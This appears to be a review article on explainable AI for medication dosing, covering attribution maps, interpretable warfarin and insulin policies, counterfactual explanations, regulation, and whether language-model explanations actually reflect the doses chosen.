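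Physicians would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the single recommendation. They did better because they often changed a poor recommendation slightly, for example by keeping its fluid plan and adjusting the vasopressor, so high agreement with the recommendations would have been a bad result. The experiment compared formats of advice rather than explanations, but it suggests that a simple recommendation can prompt a doctor to reconsider the patient, while extra information may distract from the case. One participant found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

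Explanations have helped in some image-based tasks. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), Prinster and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples. A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch of lung and judge whether it is abnormal. A doctor can't check a dose this way from a bar showing that lactate raised it, because the doctor already knows the lactate level and the bar doesn't show whether the dose is right for that level.

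### Why a plausible map can raise agreement without improving judgement

Suppose 80 of 100 recommended doses are good and 20 are bad, and doctors accept 60% of each because they can't tell them apart. They accept 48 good doses and 12 bad ones. If an attribution map that looks sensible every time raises acceptance to 75%, they accept 60 good doses and 15 bad ones. Trust and agreement have both gone up, but the doctors now reject only five bad doses instead of eight, and the share of accepted doses that are good is still 80%.

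The map can improve doctors' judgement only if it looks wrong more often for bad doses than for good ones. If it looked sensible for 72 of the good doses but only six of the bad ones, doctors who accepted only doses with sensible maps would accept a good dose 92% of the time.

Dosing maps often can't warn a doctor that a recommended dose is wrong. Low blood pressure and high lactate are reasons to give a vasopressor, so a map is likely to highlight them whether the policy recommends a suitable dose or three times as much. Forcing explanations to match expert opinion makes this worse by removing some of the odd explanations that might have alerted the doctor.

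People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the advice itself. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations, but the explanations did not significantly change their confidence or their acceptance of the advice. Eye tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to judge. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes that, in clinical research, almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

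### People who dose their own insulin

People with diabetes make many more insulin decisions than their doctors do, but research on how explanations affect patients consists mostly of interviews. The review *Human Factors and Data Logging Processes With the Use of Advanced Technology* describes adults with type 1 diabetes who wanted automated advice on correction doses and background insulin, but who would need to understand how the system arrived at the advice before handing over control. In another study in the review, people who were confident in their own arithmetic tended to stop using dose calculators over time.

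In *Challenges of maintaining research protocol fidelity in a clinical care setting*, patients in an insulin trial usually trusted the staff more than the computer that suggested their doses. One said, "I'd trust the nurse every time," because the nurse saw the patient in person. Some patients negotiated smaller dose increases after having low blood glucose. They worried that the computer did not know how sensitive they were to insulin, and a list of the inputs behind the dose would not have addressed that worry.

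Trials with patients have mainly tested dosing advice as a whole. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* describes two randomised trials of insulin decision support that measured time in the target glucose range. One found no significant improvement. In the other, people who followed an automated system for six months did no worse than people whose doctors adjusted their insulin. Such trials can show whether advice is good enough to follow, but not whether an explanation would help a patient notice a bad dose.

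### The "false hope" argument

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias that their supporters promise for individual patients.

They argue that a doctor needs to know whether to accept this recommendation for this patient, and that a map shows which information mattered but not how the model used it. A heatmap on a chest X-ray may highlight an area with signs of pneumonia, but the model could have responded to the outline of the heart or to a quirk of the scanner. Doctors tend to assume that the model responded to what they would have seen themselves. With a dosing policy, a doctor who sees blood pressure highlighted will probably assume that the policy understands what low pressure means for the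 patient.

Ghassemi and colleagues also argue that explanations can be wrong. Most are approximations of the model, and nobody can guarantee that a particular one is accurate. A doctor who doubts a recommendation must therefore decide whether to doubt its explanation too. Finally, seeing an explanation may make people less alert to errors. The paper concludes that hospitals should rely on thorough testing of the model in different groups of patients. Medicine already relies on testing for drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

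*Beware explanations from AI in health care* makes a related argument against requiring developers to add explanations to a finished black-box model. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, the paper calls the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand the model better.

The experiments support the argument's conclusion better than its last premise. Nagendran and colleagues found no extra influence from the explanation, and Jacobs and colleagues' results fit either a harmful effect or none. The insulin study does not rule out a modest benefit for junior clinicians. No experiment described here shows that an attribution map helped doctors reject a bad dose.

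One reply is that explanations are useful to people other than clinicians. Ghassemi and colleagues also see a role for them in developing and auditing models. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives an example in which a model correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous, but the explanation showed that it had used the eyeball instead of the tumour. Developers now often remove eyes and skulls from such images before training. Prendin and colleagues also used SHAP to find that an insulin forecaster had learned the wrong sign. Developers and auditors have time to repeat the calculation, change the inputs and compare thousands of cases, whereas a doctor has one chart and perhaps 90 seconds.

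Another argument for explanations is that sepsis policies are hard to test. Testing works well for a diagnostic model whose answers researchers can later check, but checking a sepsis policy that way would take a trial. In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 study, the recommendations seemed better than doctors' decisions overall, but not in some kinds of complex case. Doctors will therefore still have to judge individual doses. That is a good reason to want help, but it doesn't show that attribution maps provide it.

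*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) proposes minimum standards for explanations that depend on the clinical situation and its risks. Under these standards, an explanation must let doctors and patients understand what the model's output means for care, but it doesn't have to be exhaustive.

### What regulators ask developers to explain

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The agency asks developers to describe in plain language the inputs, the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing, and to tell users about missing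 or unusual patient data. An attribution map could supplement this information but would not replace it.

Many dosing systems fall outside the exemption, which does not cover advice given directly to patients. The FDA also does not apply it to time-critical decisions, which would probably include vasopressor doses in septic shock. Software outside the exemption has to meet the requirements for medical devices, but these do not rule out black-box models. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by the time it was published used such models. Taku and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for the United States, in claiming that regulatory approval requires more interpretability than black-box models offer.

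The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. Most dosing software would fall into this category. Developers must make such systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and any features that help explain the output. The people overseeing the system must be able to override it and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

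The Act does not prescribe SHAP, attention maps or any other method. It gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation, but this right applies to a separate list of uses, such as credit scoring, and not to medical devices in general. As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements do not apply to medical devices. The Act originally set their start date as August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest.

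## What else can explain a recommended dose?

An attribution map doesn't state the rule that produced a dose, and it can't show what would happen to the patient on a lower dose. To address these gaps, researchers have used policies simple enough to read, searches for better doses, and language models that write out a reason.

### From a network to a three-row table

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the dose patients need can vary more than 20-fold. Clinics use a number called the INR to measure how slowly the blood clots, and adjust the dose to bring the INR into a target range, usually 2 to 3. Many use a printed table that gives a percentage change in dose for each range of INR.

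In *An Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Model for Warfarin Maintenance Dosing*, Anzabi Zadeh, Street and Thomas (2024) aimed to extract such a table from a neural network. They trained the network by reinforcement learning on simulated patients, with a reward that fell as the INR moved away from 2.5. Every seven days, the network used the last two INR readings and the previous dose to choose one of 21 percentage changes to the dose.

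During training, the researchers also shaped the network's choices to make them easier to summarise, which they call *action forging*. One technique adds a penalty

$$L = \sum_j \lVert W_j \rVert_2$$

where $W_j$ is the list of weights that feeds option $j$. The penalty can push a whole list to zero, which removes that option for every patient. The other technique raises the score of "no change" and slightly lowers the scores of small changes. The resulting network used only three options in testing, and it left the dose alone in 62% of decisions.

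The final step was *policy distillation*, which trains a simple model to reproduce the choices of a complex one. The researchers fitted a decision tree to the network's choices with the latest INR as its only input, then merged redundant branches by hand:

| INR | Change in dose |
|---|---|
| 2.27 or lower | +60% |
| Above 2.27, up to 2.94 | None |
| Above 2.94 | −50% |

The surrogates in earlier sections explain a network that stays in use. This table would replace the network, so it is the policy, and its faithfulness is not in question. The cost is in performance, measured here as the share of time that simulated patients spent in the target range:

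| Policy | All patients | Patients highly sensitive to warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Network after action forging | 85.1% | 82.0% |
| Three-row table | 78.0% | 49.3% |
| Aurora, a standard protocol | 68.8% | 27.0% |
| Intermountain, a standard protocol | 56.6% | 11.5% |

Action forging barely reduced performance. Most of the loss came from replacing the network with the tree, probably because the tree ignores the previous INR and dose. Two patients with an INR of 2.2 get the same 60% dose increase, even if one patient's INR was 1.5 a week ago and is rising fast.

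A doctor can spot such problems without running any tests. Under the table, a patient with an INR of 2.2 would get a large dose increase, even though 2.2 is already in the target range. A patient on 5 mg whose INR falls below the lower threshold and then rises above the upper one would go to 8 mg and then to 4 mg. The two standard protocols adjust the regular dose by at most 10% in one and 15% in the other. Anzabi Zadeh and colleagues suggest that the thresholds may reflect their reward formula and their simulated patients. The table doesn't include a reason for them, and nobody has tried it on real patients.

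### A linear rule inside a familiar formula

Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning*, kept their policy readable from the start. Their system, ABBA, is for people who inject insulin and check their glucose with individual blood tests. It keeps a standard formula for mealtime doses and adjusts two of the numbers in it:

$$\text{bolus} = \left(\frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{ICR} + \frac{\text{glucose} - \text{target}}{CF}\right) \times PS - \text{insulin on board}$$

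$ICR$ is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and $CF$ is the fall in glucose that one unit produces. $PS$ scales the dose to the patient's current physical state. ABBA learns separate adjustments to $ICR$ and $PS$ for breakfast, lunch and dinner, and also adjusts the daily dose of long-acting insulin.

For breakfast and lunch, the learned part of each adjustment is

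$$P = \theta_{high} F_{high} + \theta_{low} F_{low}$$

where $F_{high}$ and $F_{low}$ measure how far recent readings were above 180 mg/dL or below 70. Training sets the two coefficients. If all readings were in range, both features are zero and nothing changes. For $ICR$, the system averages $P$ with a fixed safety rule that gives more insulin after high readings and less after low ones. In type 1 diabetes, the new $ICR$ is the old one multiplied by $1 + 0.5P$.

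A patient can follow every step of the dose calculation and its later adjustment with a calculator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person with a glucose of 200 eats 60 g of carbohydrate. The target is 120, $ICR$ is 10, $CF$ is 40, $PS$ is 1, and 1 unit is still active. The dose is 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. If high readings after this meal lead to a combined $P$ of −0.2, $ICR$ falls to 9 and the dose for the same meal would be about 7.7 units.

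The coefficients can also reflect a patient's glucose patterns. For one simulated adult, the learned line for breakfast was almost flat, while the line for dinner gave much more insulin after high readings. This patient's glucose was above range for 53% of the time between 22:00 and midnight during the first 15 days, and that share later fell to zero.

Over 90 days, 101 simulated adults with type 1 diabetes spent 80.1% of the time in range with ABBA, compared with 70.6% with a standard calculator. Time below 70 mg/dL fell from 4.4% to 0.9%. In the simulation, everyone followed every recommendation. It also compared ABBA with a fixed calculator rather than a neural network, so it does not show how much performance, if any, is lost by using the linear form. Panagiotou and colleagues plan to test the system in a randomised trial called MELISSA.

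ABBA updates its coefficients after each meal, so a plot made on Monday may not explain Friday's dose. Visible coefficients can also be wrong, as they were in Namazi and Shakeri's linear glucose forecaster.

### Choosing among the doses doctors usually give

A policy can also be easier to explain if it never strays far from common practice. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, fitted decision trees to doctors' recorded choices, so that each end point, or leaf, of a tree contains patients whom doctors treat in similar ways. The new policy keeps the $k$ most common treatments in the leaf and rescales their probabilities:

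$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\hat\mu(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b\,\in\,\text{top } k} \hat\mu(b \mid s)}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the tree's estimate of how often doctors choose each treatment. If doctors give a low dose to 50% of the patients in a leaf, no drug to 30% and a high dose to 20%, a policy with $k = 2$ gives the low dose with probability 0.625 and no drug with probability 0.375. With $k = 1$, it always gives the low dose. The explanation is the path through the tree plus what doctors usually do for such patients.

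The researchers tried this on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. The table shows averages over 50 random splits of the data:

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded treatment | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | 75.1 | 629 |
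| Best recorded outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random treatment | 97.9 | 2 |

Random treatment gets the highest estimated value, but that estimate means little because it rests on about two patients. The estimate for the policy with the three most common treatments is much better supported, but its advantage over doctors is less than 2 percentage points of survival. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded differences between patients could bias these estimates. The method also cannot recommend a good treatment that doctors rarely use, and it repeats any mistake that most of them make.

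In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) focused on situations where doctors disagree. They used data from 15,653 intensive care stays to identify 19 groups of similar patients with low blood pressure who had received different treatments. Their policy chooses treatment only for these groups and otherwise follows usual practice, so clinicians can review every recommendation.

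Such a review revealed some questionable advice. In the two groups with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment. The researchers suggest that these patients may do badly whatever doctors give them, and they call for further discussion of these cases. The policies choose only between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both, so they can't be used to explain the size of a dose.

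*Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) proposes showing a small set of typical recorded cases when a policy is too complex to list in full. A doctor could then see which kinds of patients a new policy would treat differently from current practice.

### What would have to be different?

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different result. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) discusses methods that look for a similar state in which the policy would act differently. Under the invented insulin rule from earlier sections, a patient with a glucose of 220 mg/dL and 2 units of insulin on board gets 1 unit. The dose would be half a unit if glucose were 195 mg/dL, or if 3 units were on board. Anyone can check this by running the policy again, without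 predicting anything about the patient's body.

Changing the dose is harder to evaluate, because someone has to predict how the patient would have responded. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulator to make that prediction for insulin. They start from one hour of recorded treatment, with a dose every three minutes, and look for a similar sequence of doses that earns more reward. The search maximises

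$$G(\tau') - \lambda \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

$G(\tau')$ is the total reward of the alternative hour, $a_i$ are the recorded doses and $a'_i$ the alternatives. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from the record, and $\delta$ prevents division by zero. The researchers train a second policy that produces alternatives for many recorded hours, so they don't have to search separately for each one. They can also fix some doses in advance, for example 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL. In their main example, the recorded hour had a reward of 12.8 and the best alternative had 13.7.

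The distance formula measures changes in proportion to the recorded dose. If $\delta$ is negligible, an extra 0.02 units adds 0.2 to the distance when the recorded dose was 0.10 units, and 1.0 when it was 0.02. The extra insulin is the same in both cases, so the smallest change by this formula may not be the one a doctor would consider smallest. The one-hour window is a more serious limitation because insulin acts for several hours, so an alternative can earn more reward within the hour and still cause low glucose later.

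AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by the paper's first author, reports better alternatives in over 50–80% of test cases across two tasks, insulin dosing and landing a simulated spacecraft. A case counts as a success if any of several simulated runs gets a higher reward than the recorded one. In one version of the spacecraft task, the original policy met this standard in 61% of cases without any new training, so a higher reward does not by itself show that the changed actions were responsible.

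The answer also depends on how well the simulator matches the patient. Suppose a patient's glucose stayed at 220 mg/dL. If each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL in the simulator, the counterfactual is that 2 more units would have brought it to 140. If each unit actually lowers this patient's glucose by 80, the same 2 units would have brought it to 60, which is dangerously low. Replacing the simulator with a model learned from records can also introduce confounding.

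A doctor who asks "Why not a lower dose?" needs a comparison with that dose. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes methods that start with the user's proposed action, let the policy make the later decisions, and compare the rewards with those of the original plan. *TalkToAgent* (2025) accepts broader requests, such as a request for a more cautious strategy. A language model writes code for the alternative policy, and a simulation estimates how the results would differ, so the comparison is only as reliable as the simulation. It might show, for example, that a lower insulin dose reduces the risk of low glucose but adds two hours above range.

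### Changes the patient could make

GlyTwin looks for changes in behaviour that would prevent high glucose after a meal. Arefeen, Khamesian and colleagues (2025), in *GlyTwin*, built it with data from 50 people with type 1 diabetes who used automated insulin pumps. A neural network first predicts whether glucose will go above 180 mg/dL. If it predicts a high reading, the system searches for a new set of inputs $X^*$ close to the original $X$:

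$$\min_{X^*}\;\left[CE\left(f(X^*), \text{normal}\right) + (1-R)\odot|X^*-X| + d(X^*, \text{data})\right]$$

The first term is small when the network $f$ confidently predicts normal glucose. The second penalises changes, with a lower penalty for those the user or doctor prefers, as recorded in $R$. The third keeps the suggestion close to values found in the data.

The system changes one input at a time. It can alter the carbohydrate in the meal by 5 g, the insulin by half a unit, the timing of the injection by five minutes, or the glucose level before eating by 10 mg/dL. At each step, it estimates how much each change would affect the predicted chance of normal glucose, adds the preference weights, and makes the change with the highest score. It normally stops when the predicted chance reaches 60%. In one example, it suggests that a 69-year-old woman eat 10 g less carbohydrate and wait for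 her glucose to fall before the meal.

The researchers checked GlyTwin's suggestions with a separate model trained on the same kind of data, which predicted normal glucose for 85.8% of them. A physiological simulator predicted normal glucose for 90%. DiCE, an existing general-purpose method, scored 85.2% and 86.2% on the same two checks, so GlyTwin's advantage was small.

The insulin advice is doubtful for several reasons. The total insulin for a meal includes every bolus up to the glucose peak, so it can include corrections that the pump gave because glucose was already rising. The network classifies glucose only as high or normal, with no category for low readings. GlyTwin also ignores insulin on board, and in about 18% of the high-glucose cases it suggested injecting later. Arefeen and colleagues suspect that the delay avoids overlapping doses. They have not tested the suggestions on patients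 and plan to have clinicians review them first.

GlyTwin's advice also doesn't explain why a pump or policy chose its dose. It describes what would change a forecast, and the pump's software may work quite differently.

### Reasons written by a language model

Written explanations are the easiest kind to read but the hardest to check. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) trained language models to choose insulin doses and explain them. It started with an ordinary reinforcement learning policy, the "expert", trained on simulated patients. Software converted the expert's doses to text, along with a labelled description of each state that included details such as the current glucose, its trend and the insulin on board. Sarkar then fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to produce the expert's dose from the description.

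Before the pump acts, a separate safety layer checks each dose. It limits the total active insulin and blocks extra insulin when glucose is falling quickly towards a low level. The reported results are for ten simulated adults and ten simulated adolescents:

| Controller | Adults: time in range | Adults: severe failures | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
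| Conventional therapy, with meals announced | 69.8% | 0.35% | 70.2% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement learning expert | 69.1% | 2.79% | 63.7% | 4.93% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 1.70% | 64.1% | 1.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5% | 1.60% | 64.3% | 1.48% |

A severe failure means glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL. Both language models had fewer severe failures than the expert they learned from, but more than conventional therapy. Sarkar suggests that expressing doses as text smooths out the expert's extreme actions. The safety layer could also explain the improvement, since the paper describes it only for the language models. Sarkar calls the figures "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites an earlier paper, so it is unclear which come from new simulations.

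Human evaluators looked at 100 scenarios and judged over 90% of the explanations consistent with the sensor data and good diabetes education. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but Sarkar reports no test of whether the stated reasons determine the dose.

The explanations may not show why the models chose a dose. The expert supplied doses but no reasons, so the training described in the paper could not teach the models why the expert chose a dose. In the published examples, the dose comes before the explanation, and a language model generates text in order, so the explanation can't have influenced the dose. The safety layer can then change the dose, which leaves the patient with reasons for a dose that the pump didn't give. Sarkar also proposes that a future version use a smaller model for dosing while explanations run separately on a phone, which would further separate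 the explanation from the dosing decision. In Kumar and colleagues' sepsis system, a separate language model already writes the rationale.

A developer could test the stated reasons directly. One published explanation attributes a cautious dose of 0.75 units partly to the 0.8 units of insulin still active. If that is true, changing only the active insulin in the description to zero should make the model recommend a larger dose. Repeating this test for many explanations would show how often the stated reasons affect the dose.

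Language models could also take in information that other controllers can't easily use. *DiabAgent* (2026), which studies language model agents working alongside an automatic controller, points out that rule-based systems are limited in how they use free text, such as a patient's treatment notes. An explanation that mentions a note could be tested the same way, by removing the note and checking whether the dose changes.

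### Which method answers which question?

| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved this dose? | Attribution for the dose, or for the preference over another dose | Depends on the reference input and does not show whether the dose is right |
| What rule produced the dose? | A short table or linear rule that is itself the policy | May perform worse, and a readable rule can still be wrong |
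| What do doctors usually give such patients? | A policy restricted to common treatments | Repeats common mistakes and rules out unusual treatments |
| What if the patient's measurements were different? | Change the inputs and run the policy again | The altered patient must be realistic |
| What if the doses had been different? | A search for a similar sequence of doses with more reward | Depends on the simulator, the reward and how long the simulation runs |
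| Why not a lower dose? | A simulated comparison of the two doses | Depends on the predicted response to each dose |
| What could the patient do differently? | A search over meals, insulin and timing, as in GlyTwin | Changes a forecast and may not change the patient's glucose |
| Can the system give its reason in words? | A language model's explanation, with tests that change the stated reasons | Without those tests, the reason may have no connection to the dose |
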